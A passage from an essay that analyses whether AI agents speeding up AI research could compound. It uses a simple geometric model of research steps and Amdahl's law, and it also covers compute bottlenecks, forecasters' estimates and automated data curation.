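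Time saved on work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building an extra dashboard, does not bring a model's release forward by the same amount. But some neglected work matters a lot for data. Few teams would pay people to read thousands of reinforcement learning tasks to look for unfair tests, yet the audit of SWE-Gym described earlier found many, and training on the audited tasks seems to have produced a better model. This gain comes from quality, so a survey of time saved would not measure it.

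Extra work also uses the same limited supply of chips. If agents suggest five times as many experiments but the team can't run any more of them, it only has a longer list to choose from. Anthropic's complaint about having more ideas than it can pursue suggests that it has reached this point in some areas. The reply is therefore convincing where analysis replaces an experiment that needs a lot of compute or removes a fault from the data, but weak where analysis mainly produces more ideas to test.

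### When faster research leads to even faster research

A one-off doubling in speed matters much less than one that leads to another. If better models speed up the research that produces better models, the effect could compound. In the subtitle of her essay, Cotra extrapolates to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She calls the extrapolation naive, and it depends mostly on that condition.

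A small model shows what the condition requires. Let the first step of progress take one year. Each step makes research g times faster, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next step takes d times as much research. The steps then last

1, d/g, (d/g)², (d/g)³, …

years. If g is 1.5 and d is 1.2, each step takes 80% as long as the one before. The sum of all the steps is 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five years, however many there are. No real process can fit endless progress into five years, so the assumptions must fail at some point, but a great deal could happen first. If g is 1.5 and d is 1.8, each step takes 20% longer than the last, and progress slows down even though research keeps getting faster.

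Amdahl's law limits g. Suppose AI can speed up 60% of research, and the remaining 40% consists of long training runs and decisions that people insist on making themselves. Research can then never go more than 2.5 times as fast as it did at the start. The early steps may shorten quickly. But as research approaches that limit, g falls towards 1 while d stays the same, so the steps grow longer again. A year of acceleration can't show whether the steps will keep shortening or grow longer again, because both paths look alike at the beginning.

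Forecasters have recently underestimated the speed-up. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR did not find bottlenecks, which makes continued acceleration a serious possibility for the next year or so. This is much weaker evidence about later years, since fixing one bottleneck often uncovers another.

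Automated data work could affect both numbers. Saving curators' time raises g, but only until the project is no longer waiting for them. Creating data that people could not have supplied may keep d down. Bengio and colleagues name a shortage of data as one thing that could slow progress before 2030, and agents that write valid new problems or audit thousands of old ones would postpone the shortage. A developer could then benefit even if no project finished sooner, because later models would still have new data to learn from.
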